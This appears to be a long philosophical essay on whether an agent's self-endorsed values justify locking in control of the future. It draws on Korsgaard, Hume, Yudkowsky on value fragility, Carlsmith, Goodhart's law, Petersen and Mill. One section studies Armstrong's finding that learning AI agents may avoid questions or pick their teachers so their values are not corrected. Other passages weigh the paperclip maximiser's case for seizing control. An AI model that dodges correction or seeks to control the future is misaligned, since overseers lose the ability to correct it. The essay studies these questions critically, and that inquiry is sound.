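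On Korsgaard's reading, Hume follows this suggestion in his later work, asking whether morality looks worth having from the standpoint of self-interest as well as from its own. The difficult case is the "sensible knave", who is generally honest but cheats when he can profit without damaging the system of justice he benefits from. Hume admitted that it would be hard to argue such a man out of this. Korsgaard thinks Hume's theory of sympathy supplies an answer. People catch one another's feelings, including others' feelings about them, so unless the knave is very hardened, the thought that others would despise him if they knew will make him despise himself.

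If that is true of human beings, then morality passes a test that is independent of morality, which is better evidence than morality's approval of itself. Korsgaard concludes that, on this approach, human nature as a whole has authority for human beings, since no one can challenge it from outside. However, the result applies only to creatures who come to feel what others feel. It supports a broad human morality of fairness and benevolence, but it doesn't settle whether the founder's school should teach the violin or the trumpet.

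Adam Smith raises a different objection to Hutcheson, who claimed that a moral sense can't itself be virtuous or vicious, just as eyesight can't be black or white. In *Of Those Systems Which Make Sentiment the Principle of Approbation*, a chapter of his *Theory of Moral Sentiments*, Smith argues that by this reasoning, a man whose nature made him admire cruelty would be strange and inconvenient to live with, but not wicked. He asks the reader to picture someone cheering as a tyrant has an innocent person put to death. He thinks we would hate the spectator even more than the tyrant, who may at least have acted out of jealousy or fear.

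Smith's explanation is that we approve of other people's approval when it matches our own. The cheering man may be entirely satisfied with his feelings, even after examining them carefully, but that gives the rest of the crowd no reason to think better of him. If Smith is right, onlookers treat every value system's approval of itself this way, including those of decent people. They disregard that approval and use their own standards to judge what the value system approves of.

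### The Mafioso and Caligula

Korsgaard's own theory is stricter than the one she finds in Hume. She thinks morality gets its authority from the will of a person who reflects on her motives and acts only on those she can endorse. People do this through what she calls practical identities, descriptions such as "parent" or "teacher" under which they value themselves. Someone who betrays such an identity no longer recognizes herself in what she has done, and in Korsgaard's view this is how obligations bind people.

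The political philosopher G. A. Cohen, a commentator on the published lectures, replied with the example of an idealized Mafioso. The Mafioso lives by a code of strength and honor, and sees no value in keeping promises or relieving suffering for its own sake. When the code demands something hideous that he would rather not do, he makes himself do it because he could not otherwise live with himself. He reflects on his motives and endorses them, so he seems to have exactly the kind of obligation Korsgaard describes.

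Korsgaard's defense is that the Mafioso has stopped reflecting too soon. If he asked why his identity as a man of honor should matter, he would find that he needs some identity because he is a human being and must act for reasons. To take any of his roles seriously, he must value his own humanity, and she argues that he must then value it in other people too. *Deep Reflection* defends an orthodox Kantian version of her theory along these lines. It argues that J. David Velleman, who reads her position as making concessions, has confused her account of identity with his own account of human agency.

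The dispute is over the last part of the Kantian argument. The Mafioso could agree that he values his own humanity and still ask why he should care about anyone else's. Kantians answer that reasons are shareable by nature and can't be private to one person. Critics think this answer brings in a concern for other people that reflection alone doesn't supply.

Neither outcome helps step 4 much. If Cohen is right, a brutal code can pass the test of reflective endorsement, so passing doesn't show that a value system is good. If Korsgaard is right, passing is a real achievement, but anyone who passes will value the humanity of everyone else, which is a reason not to take control of other people's future.

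Street accepts the conclusion that Cohen uses as an objection. She thinks that practical reason alone doesn't commit anyone to particular values, so someone could be perfectly coherent and still appalling. The standard example is an ideally coherent Caligula, whose highest aim is to torture other people for fun. He knows all the relevant facts, has made no mistakes in reasoning, and has thought about his aim for as long as anyone could ask. On Street's view, he has conclusive reason to torture people.

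Some of these characters are harder to construct than they seem. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pleasure and pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to whatever will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Street argued that he is coherent in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a critical reply on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, she distinguished two ways of understanding him. In one, his indifference ends when Tuesday begins, and he spends the day regretting the operation he scheduled. She pointed out that his earlier and later selves would then be effectively at war, with the earlier ones plotting to make the Tuesday self suffer. The reply proposes a third interpretation.

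Requiring values to be stable would probably exclude a man who is in conflict with himself every week, but it wouldn't exclude Caligula, who wants the same cruel thing every day.

Many philosophers think Caligula so obviously has no good reason to torture people that the example refutes theories like Street's. Others accept the example and say that people can oppose him wholeheartedly without believing he has made a mistake. Both sides agree that he could pass every test of coherence and reflection. So either those tests don't detect moral error, or someone can want to torture everyone without being mistaken, in which case his not being mistaken gives the rest of the world no reason to let him have his way.

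### The same argument from a paperclip maximiser

The symmetry objection is that a machine that cares only about paperclips can repeat the same four steps, because none of them depends on what G is. The founder can't use the argument to defend her charter over the bandmaster's, because it supports his equally well. If it established that her goals alone deserved control of the future, it would establish the same about his and the machine's, and at most one of those conclusions can be true. Each of them can truthfully say that nothing ranks higher than their own goals by their own standard, so the error must be in what the argument infers from that.

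The objection has less force against step 3. Two chess players can each have a reason to win the same game without contradiction, even though they can't both win, because each player's reason depends on that player's aims. In the same way, the founder, the bandmaster and the machine can all have reasons to seek control. The contradiction appears when someone moves from "I have a reason, given my goals" to "my goals deserve control", because the second claim is supposed to be true for everybody.

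A defender can reply that Hutcheson's point, that people judge values by the values they already hold, also applies to whoever raises the symmetry objection. If she thinks that two value systems should have equal standing because they approve of themselves equally, she is relying on a principle of fairness. That principle is itself a value, and some value systems, such as the paperclip maximiser's, don't include it. And if a rival's matching claim were a reason to give up one's values, nobody could keep any, since a possible agent could always make the same claim for the opposite values. People who oppose torture, for example, would have to doubt their view because Caligula is equally sure of his.

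Defending beliefs involves the same circularity. A scientist who defends careful experiment by pointing to its record is using careful experiment to assess that record. A fortune-teller can defend her crystal ball in the same circular way, but it would be absurd for the scientist to give the ball equal weight for that reason. The scientist has to judge the ball by the best methods she has. Korsgaard makes a similar point about the understanding, which people can check only by using it.

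This reply is convincing within its limits. The founder can reasonably keep loving the violin after she learns that the bandmaster loves the trumpet as much. She can spend her own money on it and argue for it. She can also resist a machine that would turn the school into paperclips, and she doesn't need its agreement to lock it out.

According to the reply, a rival's self-approval doesn't count against her, but the reason for this applies to everyone. If the machine's approval of its goal gives her no evidence that paperclips are good, then her approval of her charter gives the bandmaster no evidence that the violin is good. He may keep his values on the same grounds as she keeps hers. Everyone can be permitted to keep their own values at the same time, but only one of them can control the whole future, so a claim to that control has to rest on something that distinguishes the claimant from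 the rest.

If she wants to settle the bandmaster's future as well as her own, he is one of the people she owes a justification. She might insist that by her own standards her goals do deserve control, and that no one can assess the claim from outside all standards. That is true, but the bandmaster has his own standards, and repeating her ranking, which he already knows, doesn't justify her control to him.

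The reply is also weakest when the people who disagree with the founder are most like her. The scientist can ignore the crystal ball because she has independent grounds for thinking it doesn't work, but she can't so easily ignore a colleague who used the same methods on the same data and got a different answer. The founder shares almost no standards with a paperclip maximiser, so its disagreement is very little evidence about whether she has made a mistake by her own standards. A cellist who has taught children for forty years, and who wants the same things for them as the founder does, is better placed to notice what the charter has left out. If the charter can't be amended, it overrules the cellist's objections as well as the maximiser's.

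## Whose values does the argument shut out?

Whether the founder should regret overruling the cellist depends on how much a small difference in values matters when someone can act on it across the whole future. If near agreement is good enough, she can leave later decisions to people like the cellist. Otherwise, step 3 gives her a reason to exclude them too.

### Why small differences might matter

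Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* that a future shaped by almost all human values can still be worthless. Besides the mind that never gets bored, he describes two others that are each missing one value. One wants to feel that it has made a discovery or helped a friend but doesn't care whether it has, so it gives itself the feelings and does nothing else. The other makes real discoveries but places no value on conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. He thinks several small errors would do this much damage, but not that every small error would.

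He also rejects the hope that the usefulness of novelty would lead any advanced mind to dislike repetition. Exploring is useful until a mind has found a good option. After that, he expects most possible minds to stick with the best thing they have found.

In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith looks for a general argument behind these examples. The closest he finds is a version of Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this can happen. In the simplest, called regressional, a measure equals the true goal plus random noise. Picking the option with the highest score partly selects for lucky noise, so the option is good but not as good as it looks.

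In extremal Goodhart, searching for high scores leads into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind speed, which depends on height one way near the ground and another way above the atmospheric boundary layer. Someone who had learned the first relationship perfectly would still make bad predictions above that layer.

Two people's values might likewise agree in familiar cases but diverge in extreme ones. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, points out that people built moral systems to fit familiar cases, so under all of them giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is wrong. Taken to extremes, he suggests, utilitarianism would mean filling the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious morality would mean people singing praises forever in giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

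A very powerful agent searches far more options than anyone has ever compared. If its ranking of the unfamiliar options is unrelated to yours, its favorite is no better for you than a random arrangement of matter, which is worth almost nothing to most people. Carlsmith says this argument is not conclusive, because it needs an account of when and why the two rankings diverge.

### From alien minds to one's own future self

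Yudkowsky applied the argument to minds that don't inherit human values. Carlsmith points out that the argument doesn't depend on species. Its premise is that slightly different values lead to very different outcomes under extreme optimisation, and people's values also differ slightly from one another's.

Some people differ from Yudkowsky in the ways his own examples describe. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with blissful lives cut off from reality. If they would still endorse this on reflection, they are in roughly the same position relative to Yudkowsky as the paperclip maximiser. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, share habits of thought and even blogs with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. Yet given unlimited power, classical utilitarians would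 aim for a universe of bliss and negative utilitarians for an empty one. Classical utilitarians might also disagree with each other about which exact experience is the most blissful. The problem is worse for selfish people, since Bob wants things for Bob and Sally wants them for Sally.

The reason for distrusting an AI's reflection was that facts correct its beliefs but not its terminal goals. On an anti-realist view, this is just as true of human beings, so a defender can't count on reflection to bring people together.

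Carlsmith then applies the same distrust to the person who holds it. Reading a book, watching a documentary, falling in love or even having indigestion might permanently change her values a little. If small differences in values are enough to ruin the future, she can't trust her later self with it either. She could trust only herself as she is at this moment, which will have passed before she can arrange to take control.

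Carlsmith calls this a deeper "atheism" because it trusts nothing except the present self. He doesn't attribute this end point to anyone, and he says it isn't Yudkowsky's view. But he claims that Yudkowsky's assumptions tend to lead there, so anyone who wants to stop earlier has to change an assumption or add a factual claim, such as that people's values converge.

The founder can limit whom the argument shuts out without adding much to it, because she already trusts some ways of changing her mind more than others. A later self who had changed only in ways she approves of now would be less of a rival than one whose values had changed because of indigestion. But different conversations could lead her to different values, each by a route she approves of. Carlsmith notes that an anti-realist has to accept some of this contingency anyway, since in some possible world she ended up caring about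 paperclips.

### What a correlation of 0.9 allows

How much is lost when someone else's favorite option wins? Suppose the founder and the cellist each score the same million plans for the school. Each set of scores follows a bell curve, with zero as the average and one standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, as the unit. Suppose also that the scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9. The cellist's expected score for a plan is then simply

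0.9 × the founder's score

The founder's favorite of a million plans will score about 4.9 with her. The cellist will give it about 4.4, which is higher than the cellist's score for all but about six of the million. The cellist's own favorite would have scored 4.9, so the cellist loses about half a standard deviation because the founder is in control. Both are better off if they search a billion plans, because the founder's favorite then scores about 6.1 with her and 5.5 with the cellist.

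Now suppose the founder and the cellist give the same score to all but one in ten thousand plans. The exceptions are plans that would produce astonishing violinists by depriving them of a childhood. The founder gives each of these plans 20, and the cellist gives each −20.

| How the two rankings are related | Correlation | Founder's score for her top plan | Cellist's score for that plan |
|---|---|---|---|
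| Jointly normal | 0.90 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Identical except for one plan in ten thousand | 0.92 | 20 | −20 |

The second pair of rankings has the higher correlation, yet the cellist considers the founder's favorite plan one of the worst possible. If the two compared their views on a thousand randomly chosen plans, they would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding no disagreement.

Fragility therefore needs the further assumption that the correlation fails at the extremes. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove a related result: the effect of heavily optimising a measure depends on how often the gap between the measure and the goal is very large (the tail of the gap's distribution). When large gaps are common enough, pushing the measure higher can do harm. They distinguish this from a weaker failure, in which pushing it higher is merely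 useless.

The calculation doesn't show that human values have thin tails. Alexander's examples suggest that moral theories diverge sharply when people follow them to their conclusions. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that extremal failures are hard to anticipate, because behavior changes abruptly as a system becomes more powerful. So the founder can't rule out a disaster just because she and the cellist have agreed for decades, but she also can't infer one just because they differ.

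### Faces and missing noses

Katja Grace, a researcher who wrote *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), doubts that Yudkowsky's examples are typical of small errors. In a passage Carlsmith quotes, she says one could call human faces "fragile" on the same grounds, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a face. But programs that learn to imitate faces don't make that kind of mistake, and almost none of the faces they produce look strange.

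A set of values that lacks boredom entirely is missing something large. A mind that learned its values from people, or a child who grew up among them, might get many details slightly wrong without leaving out anything so large. Some additions may also be harmless. *On the fragility of values* considers an agent that maximises the sum of the right values and some unrelated ones. If satisfying the right values takes few resources, the agent will satisfy them along with the others. For example, a successor who shared all the founder's values and also loved brass bands would keep the violin classes and add a room for trumpets.

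Grace's comparison weakens the claim that any small error is fatal, but it doesn't resolve the problem of extremal Goodhart. A program that imitates faces is built to produce typical ones. *Embedded Agency* argues that typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart, while optimising too hard leads to atypical ones. A program told to find the image with the highest possible score for "looks like a face" might return an image no one would recognise as a face. Similarly, the founder would have more reason to trust a successor who ran the school in roughly the usual way than one who used a formula to search for the single best school.

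### Would people agree after enough thought?

If people's values would converge on reflection, the founder could trust the bandmaster's descendants even though she can't trust the bandmaster. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) examines this hope. It starts from the view that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so rough agreement is not enough. Forethought thinks it unlikely that most people with power would reach the correct view of what makes the future good and want to act on it.

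People with very different outlooks agree today that health, wealth and freedom are good. But these are useful for nearly any goal, so the agreement may not survive once everyone has plenty of them. For example, someone who thinks well-being is pleasure and someone who thinks it is getting what one wants both favor curing diseases. With far greater power, the first might turn a life into undifferentiated bliss with hardly any wants, and the second would consider that a poor life.

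People also conform under pressure. In 1890, after intense pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church reported a revelation against polygamy, and the Church gave it up. And people haven't reflected much yet, so their values could diverge as they reflect more. Two people who walk ten metres from the same spot will still be close together, whichever way they went, but after a hundred miles a small difference in direction will have separated them.

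Past moral progress gives only limited reassurance. Modern people got their standards from the process they are judging, so they would be expected to approve of where it led. Some of that progress also happened because mistreated groups campaigned for themselves, which chickens can't do and future beings designed never to complain couldn't do either.

Better advice might help, since many moral disputes rest on factual mistakes. But people could do as politicians do now and choose advisers who take their present values for granted. Or they might hear what their wiser selves would think and ignore it. Forethought gives the example of someone buying her partner a birthday present. She suspects that after countless years of ethical reflection she would no longer favor her partner over strangers, but she may well buy the present anyway.

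Neither moral realism nor anti-realism removes the difficulty. If there are moral truths, Forethought expects them to strike most people as strange, so people might learn them and not care, or avoid learning them. If there are none, nothing leads different people to the same answer. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are the most valuable, out of a vast range that no one has ever had. Forethought compares this to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

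That last argument is only as strong as the demand for exactness. If the founder would be satisfied with a future that was very good by her standards, though far from the best possible, the bandmaster's descendants wouldn't have to produce the best one. Carlsmith himself expects that a great many people, given complete control, would create a far better future than one filled with paperclips.

### Wants that are easy to satisfy

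The regress assumes that each person wants the whole future, but many wants can be satisfied with part of it. A planner who wants a garden within walking distance of every home can stop once there are enough gardens. This planner could leave most of the world to other people and lose nothing, unlike one who wants as many gardens as possible and so can never stop.

Forethought thinks some moral views are so easily satisfied that a small fraction of all resources would give their holders a nearly ideal future. It suggests that people with common-sense values might take the Milky Way, while those who want to maximize total well-being take the other galaxies. Each group would then get almost everything it wants.

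As people get richer, they satisfy their modest wants first, and the wants that remain are those with no natural limit. These may be generous or selfish, such as a desire for ever more monuments to oneself. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, around 6 per cent of what their wealth would earn at a 5 per cent return, so wealth alone doesn't seem to make people altruistic. Carlsmith thinks it is convenient to assume that selfish wants will be satisfied and leave room for others, and that this assumption still needs evidence. He adds that if limited wants make people safe for one another, an AI might be given limited wants too, which would weaken the case for distrusting its values.

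### Trade between different values

People who disagree can still make bargains, and Forethought considers this the most promising route to a very good future. This led its authors to change their estimates. After working through these arguments, MacAskill raised his figure for the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, from less than 1 per cent of what it could be to between 5 and 10 per cent.

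Trade works best when the parties want different things, or care about different places and times. The founder and the planner can easily share a building because one wants the practice rooms and the other wants the roof. Trade also works when one outcome can satisfy both sides. People who value only bliss and people who value wisdom might build a society whose members have both, and the founder and the cellist might agree on string quartets.

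Trade is much harder when both sides have unlimited wants and need the same resources for incompatible uses. Similar values can then make it harder still. Forethought describes two people who both care about worship but follow different gods. Either could strike a better bargain with an environmentalist than with the other, because no act of worship serves both gods. The founder and the bandmaster have the same problem if they both want the hall at four o'clock.

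A good bargain also has other conditions:

- The parties must be able to enforce agreements, at a cost well below what they gain.
- No one may profit by threatening to create what others hate. Someone indifferent to animals could threaten to mistreat them unless a person who cares about them pays up, and carrying out even a few such threats could destroy much of the future's value.
- Power must be spread widely enough for good values to have a seat at the table.
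- The majority mustn't be able to ban things that matter a great deal to a minority and little to anyone else.

Timing also matters. Someone whose modest wants are still unmet might be content with a small share today. Once she is very rich, only her unlimited wants remain unmet, and she will ask for much more.

If these conditions hold, the founder can get much of what she wants without seizing control, by bargaining with people whose values differ from hers. If she seizes everything first, she removes one of the conditions, because nobody else has enough power left to bargain with her. She may not mind, since she already has what she wanted, but anyone unsure whether their own values are right has a reason to mind.

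### What the regress costs

Forethought also asks whether a person who doubts that people's values will converge should try to get as much power as possible. It grants that one could argue for this if no one's values converged with anyone else's. But it thinks people should act mainly on the possibility that values converge broadly, because they can do more good if that is true.

Forethought gives the example of someone who holds a billionth of all power in a world where values don't converge. The future is on course to achieve a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if she held all power. By multiplying her power a hundredfold over her lifetime, she could raise that to about a millionth. Suppose instead that values converge, humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and a surviving humanity will achieve 10 per cent of the possible value. Raising the chance of survival by one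 part in a hundred thousand would then add a millionth of the possible value, and Forethought thinks a person who devoted her life to it could do better than that.

This is good advice for nearly everyone, but it depends on her power staying small. Forethought makes an exception for anyone who could multiply their power enormously, and the argument for controlling the future is about such an agent. So the advice doesn't answer step 3 in the case where it matters most.

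A reader's comment on Carlsmith's essay argues that the regress leads to an absurd conclusion. If adding powerful agents with different values is always bad for you, then ordinary population growth is too, because each new person has different values and reduces your share of power. Few people think they would be better off in a world of 800 million than in one of 8 billion. AI Impacts, a research group, records the similar objection that the argument would count against anything that gives people more power.

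This objection is strong against the claim that other people's power is always a loss, but weaker against fragility, which concerns what happens when one agent has nearly all the power and optimises without limit. People today work, trade and restrain one another, and none can remake the world alone.

So the regress doesn't refute the argument. Someone could consistently believe that rankings diverge at the extremes, that reflection won't make them converge, that her wants have no limit and that no bargain would serve her, and conclude that only her present self should rule. The regress does show that this combination of beliefs has drawbacks for her, the first of which is that she loses her allies. Writers who want to keep the future in human hands usually speak for a group, but if small differences in values are fatal, each member has the same reason to shut out the rest. Forethought finds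 it hard to see why convergence should stop at the boundary of the human species, since shared human preferences are too vague to settle which futures are best.

The second problem is that control becomes almost impossible to exercise. After the founder signs the charter, trustees will have to apply her words, a judge will have to decide whether a boy of seventeen counts as a child, and she herself may have to settle disputes when she is eighty. All of them, including her older self, will have values slightly different from hers today. If she trusts them anyway, she accepts that near agreement is sometimes good enough, and she needs a reason to trust a trustee that isn't also a reason to listen to the cellist.

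## Does judging one's goals perfect rule out improving them?

The school's founder ranks nothing above her charter, so she might expect every change the trustees make after her death to be for the worse. But suppose they make three changes in their first ten years. They replace the pupils' gut strings with steel ones, which break less often, and they rule that "children" includes a boy of seventeen. Then they stop teaching the violin and put a swimming pool in the hall.

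The steel strings are an improvement by her own standard because they serve her goal better. The ruling about the boy states her goal more exactly. She never thought about his case, and might have ruled the same way if she had. Only the pool replaces her terminal goal, and only the pool has to count as a loss when she judges it by what it does for the violin.

Even that verdict holds only if she has no other standard. If her values include trusting any change of mind that comes from long talks with other teachers, a new goal she reached that way could rank above the violin by her own standards. So an agent that judges its goals perfect can still find better means to them and better ways of stating them. It has to reject different terminal goals only if its present goals are its only standard.

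### Goals that need interpreting

It is hard to draw the line between restating a goal and replacing it. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, uses the paperclip maximiser as his test case. Before the machine can make as many paperclips as possible, it has to decide what a paperclip is. It must decide whether to count staples, clips twenty nanometres long, or clips so flimsy that they would snap at the first use. Petersen's most awkward case is a clip exactly like today's that will never hold any paper, because the machine has turned all the paper and people into more clips. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, the machine is much less dangerous.

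The machine's designers could settle some of these questions in advance, but Petersen thinks plenty would remain. They could give the machine a sample and tell it to make more like it, but it would still have to work out which similarities matter.

So the machine would have to learn its own terminal goal. There is a simple argument that it can't, which Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If the machine revises its goal for a reason, that reason depends on a further standard, which was its real goal already. If it revises the goal for no reason, the change is arbitrary and the machine has learned nothing. Either way, no terminal goal improves. This is probably the most careful defense available for the second half of step 2.

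Petersen offers a counterexample in Ebenezer Scrooge, Dickens's miser, who stops caring most about money and starts caring about company. Most readers think that Scrooge's basic values changed and that he is better for it. Even if he wanted happiness all along and only found a better way to get it, "happiness" gives him hardly any guidance until he works out what it consists of, and working that out looks very much like choosing a goal. Petersen concludes that there is no sharp line between finding means to a vague end and deciding what the end is.

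Petersen draws on specificationism, the view that some practical reasoning consists of filling in ends that are too abstract to act on. The reasoner looks for coherence, making beliefs and aims fit together while leaving all of them open to revision. For example, a goal that both requires and forbids clips under twenty nanometres must be revised, and so must a goal of making clips from a material that doesn't exist. He thinks coherence avoids the dilemma because it is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a further goal.

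Petersen then tries to derive ethics from coherence. He argues that a machine that can copy itself will find no clear boundary between its future self and a descendant with the same goal, or between its earlier self and the people who designed it. It would therefore treat the designers' intentions as relevant to what its goal means, ask why they wanted paperclips, and settle on making useful ones. Since the designers' aims also run into other people's, it would end up looking for coherence among everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks may simply be ethical reasoning. He gives about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligent machines would automatically become ethical. He also concedes that the argument fails for a goal simple enough to specify exactly, such as making as many objects as possible of a fixed alloy, shape and size.

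The first half of this argument is much more persuasive than the second. The founder's charter does need interpreting, so it can't be perfect in the sense of leaving nothing to settle. But coherence doesn't determine which interpretation to choose. The paperclip maximiser could become perfectly coherent by ruling that useless clips count, and that ruling would give it the most clips. The founder can use more than coherence to choose, because she remembers what she wanted the school to do for children.

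### What locking is worth

The swimming pool is the difficult case. Suppose there is some standard by which the founder's present values could be right or wrong, and she must choose between locking them in and leaving later trustees free to change them. Let p be her credence (her confidence, from 0 to 1) that they are right. If she leaves them open, later trustees have a chance d of going wrong if her values are right, and a chance r of correcting them if they are wrong. A future with the right values counts as 1 and a future with the wrong ones as 0.

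Locking is then worth p, and openness is worth

p × (1 − d) + (1 − p) × r

Locking is therefore better when

p × d > (1 − p) × r

The left side is what she expects to lose through drift, and the right side is what she expects to gain through correction. With the invented figures d = 0.05 and r = 0.6, the two sides are equal at p = r/(r + d), or about 0.923. She should therefore leave the charter open at a credence of 0.9 and lock it at 0.95.

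She might object that a 5 per cent risk looks small only because the model has a single round. If the risk recurred every century, right values would have about a 64 per cent chance of going wrong at least once in twenty centuries. But the chance of correction would recur too. With these figures, the probability that an open school has the right values settles at 0.923, whatever it was at the start.

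| Her credence that the charter is right | Locking | Openness after one century | Openness after many centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.775 | 0.923 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.915 | 0.923 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.933 | 0.923 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.923 |

The long-run figure equals the break-even point, so she should lock the charter only if she is more confident in it than in the long-run record of people free to revise it.

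That record could be poor. If r were 0.1, the break-even point would fall to about 0.67, and locking would be the better choice at a credence of 0.9. With the original figures, locking would also be better at 0.9 if drift led to something as bad as the right values are good, scored as −1. The model also assumes that people can always correct wrong values later, but they couldn't if a generation adopted wrong values and locked them in. Whether locking is better therefore depends on these estimates.

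In the bottom row of the table, where p is 1, any risk of drift favors locking, however good later trustees are at correcting mistakes, because there are no mistakes to correct. Step 2 leads to p = 1 if "right" means "ranked highest by the present goals", since the present goals are then right by definition. The founder reaches that certainty without learning anything about the charter, and a paperclip maximiser can reach it just as easily. For the model to be useful, the founder needs a standard other than the charter, such as moral truth or what she would value on reflection, and then she has to estimate p like any other probability.

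The estimated chance that a value system is entirely right will rarely be high if the system has many parts. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, imagines someone who considers fifteen independent moral questions, such as abortion and prisons, and is 95 per cent sure on each that her society isn't making a terrible mistake. Her confidence that it has avoided a terrible mistake on all fifteen should be 0.95 to the power of 15, or about 46 per cent. The figure would be higher if a society that is right about one question is more likely to be right about the others. Williams still thinks 46 per cent is too high, because there are more than fifteen such questions and some deserve more doubt.

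To reach the break-even point of 0.923 on all fifteen questions together, the founder would need to be about 99.5 per cent sure of each. She might be that sure of a few things. She could reasonably lock in a rule against beating the pupils and leave the choice of instrument open.

### Confidence and criticism

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gives an account of how anyone comes to deserve high confidence in an opinion. He was arguing against the suppression of opinions, which he thought always assumes infallibility. He took very seriously the objection that people have to act on fallible judgement, and so may also act on it when they forbid an opinion that seems false and harmful. Governments have imposed bad taxes and fought unjust wars, yet nobody concludes that they should never tax or fight.

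Mill answers that acting on an opinion assumes much less than forbidding challenges to it. It is reasonable to presume an opinion true when everyone has been free to attack it and no one has refuted it, but preventing the attacks removes the grounds for that presumption. He thinks human judgement deserves trust because people can correct their errors through discussion and experience, so they can rely on it only while they keep the means of correction "constantly at hand". He notes that even the Catholic Church hears a devil's advocate before it declares anyone a saint.

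On this account, the founder is free to act on her charter by selling her house, hiring violin teachers and turning away trumpeters. If she has argued with cellists and bandmasters for forty years, some of her confidence is also justified. Locking the charter doesn't make it any less likely to be right, but it prevents the trustees from acting on a better objection if one turns up in the next century. Her forty years of argument can't have tested the charter against objections no one had thought of.

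Mill relies on an optimistic view of r. He says that wrong opinions and practices gradually yield to fact and argument, and supports this by observing that rational opinions and conduct are, on the whole, in the majority. But he has to use the opinions of his own day to judge which ones are rational. He also writes about opinions, which can be true or false, and a supporter of lock-in who thinks that no fact can refute a terminal value will say that discussion cannot correct one. Mill explicitly says people should be free to dispute accepted moral doctrines, but he, like the founder, needs some standard apart from those doctrines.

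Williams describes how the United States Congress tried to lock in a policy in this way in 1861. Southern states were seceding because they feared that the federal government would abolish slavery. Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have denied the government that power and blocked any later amendment on the subject. The states never ratified it. Williams understands the wish to prevent a civil war, but thinks that even supporters of slavery should have seen that they might be wrong, and that a disastrous war was better than permanently committing the country to a policy that might prove abhorrent.

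The example also shows why the model is hard to use. A supporter of slavery would have counted abolition as drift (part of d), but later generations count it as correction (part of r). Every change of terminal goals looks like drift to someone who holds the original goals, so the founder can't estimate the two chances by asking how often later people will move away from her current beliefs. She has to ask what would lead them to change their goals, and whether she would trust it.

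### Agents that choose their teachers

An agent can admit that its values may be wrong and still avoid correction. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, examined agents that learn their values as they go. In his example, an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it ought to bake cakes and a 50% chance that it ought to cause deaths. It can either bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask which is right before it acts.

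If the agent doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, which it values at half of 3, or 1.5. If it asks, it will do whatever it hears is right. Suppose it scores that later act by its present, divided values. A cake is then worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5, so asking is worth 1 on average, and the agent prefers not to ask. The same realistic method that protects a fixed goal protects the agent's uncertainty here.

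The simple fix is for the agent to score what it does after asking by the values it would then know to be correct. Under this rule, asking leads half the time to a cake worth 1 and half the time to deaths worth 3, averaging 2, so the agent asks. But Armstrong found a subtler version of the problem. If the agent can already tell that the answer will be "cake", asking will get it one cake, worth 1. If it stays ignorant, it keeps its divided values and can still cause three deaths, worth 1.5, so it avoids the question. If making cakes had been easier than causing deaths, it would have gone to great lengths to hear the same answer.

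The agent's mistake is that it foresees what it would learn but doesn't learn it. Armstrong compares this with ordinary belief. Someone who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince her should be convinced today, and her present credence has to equal the average of her possible future ones. He calls the corresponding rule for values "conservation of expected ethics". An agent that obeys it can change its mind a great deal, but none of its actions can change, on average, the probability it assigns to a given value being correct. The rule also has to hold conditional on any fact. Otherwise the agent could gain by avoiding a statement such as "the right option is the harder one", which favors neither cakes nor deaths until the agent finds out which is harder.

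Armstrong didn't know how to build an agent that obeys the full rule. He offered a cruder design that adjusts the agent's utility function each time its values change, exactly cancelling what the agent would gain or lose from the change. The agent pursues its present goal wholeheartedly, then its new one, and has no reason to prevent or hasten the switch. It also has no reason to want correction, and Armstrong notes that it might not preserve the machinery that updates its values.

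People manage their own learning in similar ways. A founder who honestly doubts her charter can consult only violinists, or ask the cellist when the cellist is too tired to argue. She therefore has partial control over r, which looks like a fact about the world in the model, and she can bring it close to zero without writing an unamendable clause.

### Choosing values one does not yet have

An agent that learns values in Armstrong's sense already has a list of candidate values and wants to know which is correct. People also acquire terminal goals that weren't on any list, sometimes on purpose. If someone who doesn't want a child judges the change by what they want now, they seem to have no reason to become a person who wants one.

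The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks the usual way around this fails. In *What You Can’t Expect When You’re Expecting* (2015), she considers people who decide whether to become parents by imagining what it would be like for them. She argues that choosing on that basis isn't rational, whatever they decide. Her *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (Paul 2019) opens with Dracula giving you one chance to become a vampire. You have already asked his followers, who are charming and think the choice is easy. A friend then tells you that he has become a vampire too, after some hesitation.

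Vampires' enthusiasm for being vampires is weak evidence that you should become one, for the same reason that people's approval of their own values is weak evidence that those values are good. Vampires judge their lives by vampire values, and might recommend becoming one just as warmly even if you would now find that life horrifying. But contented parents may also judge parenthood by values they gained from becoming parents, and it would be strange to ignore all of them.

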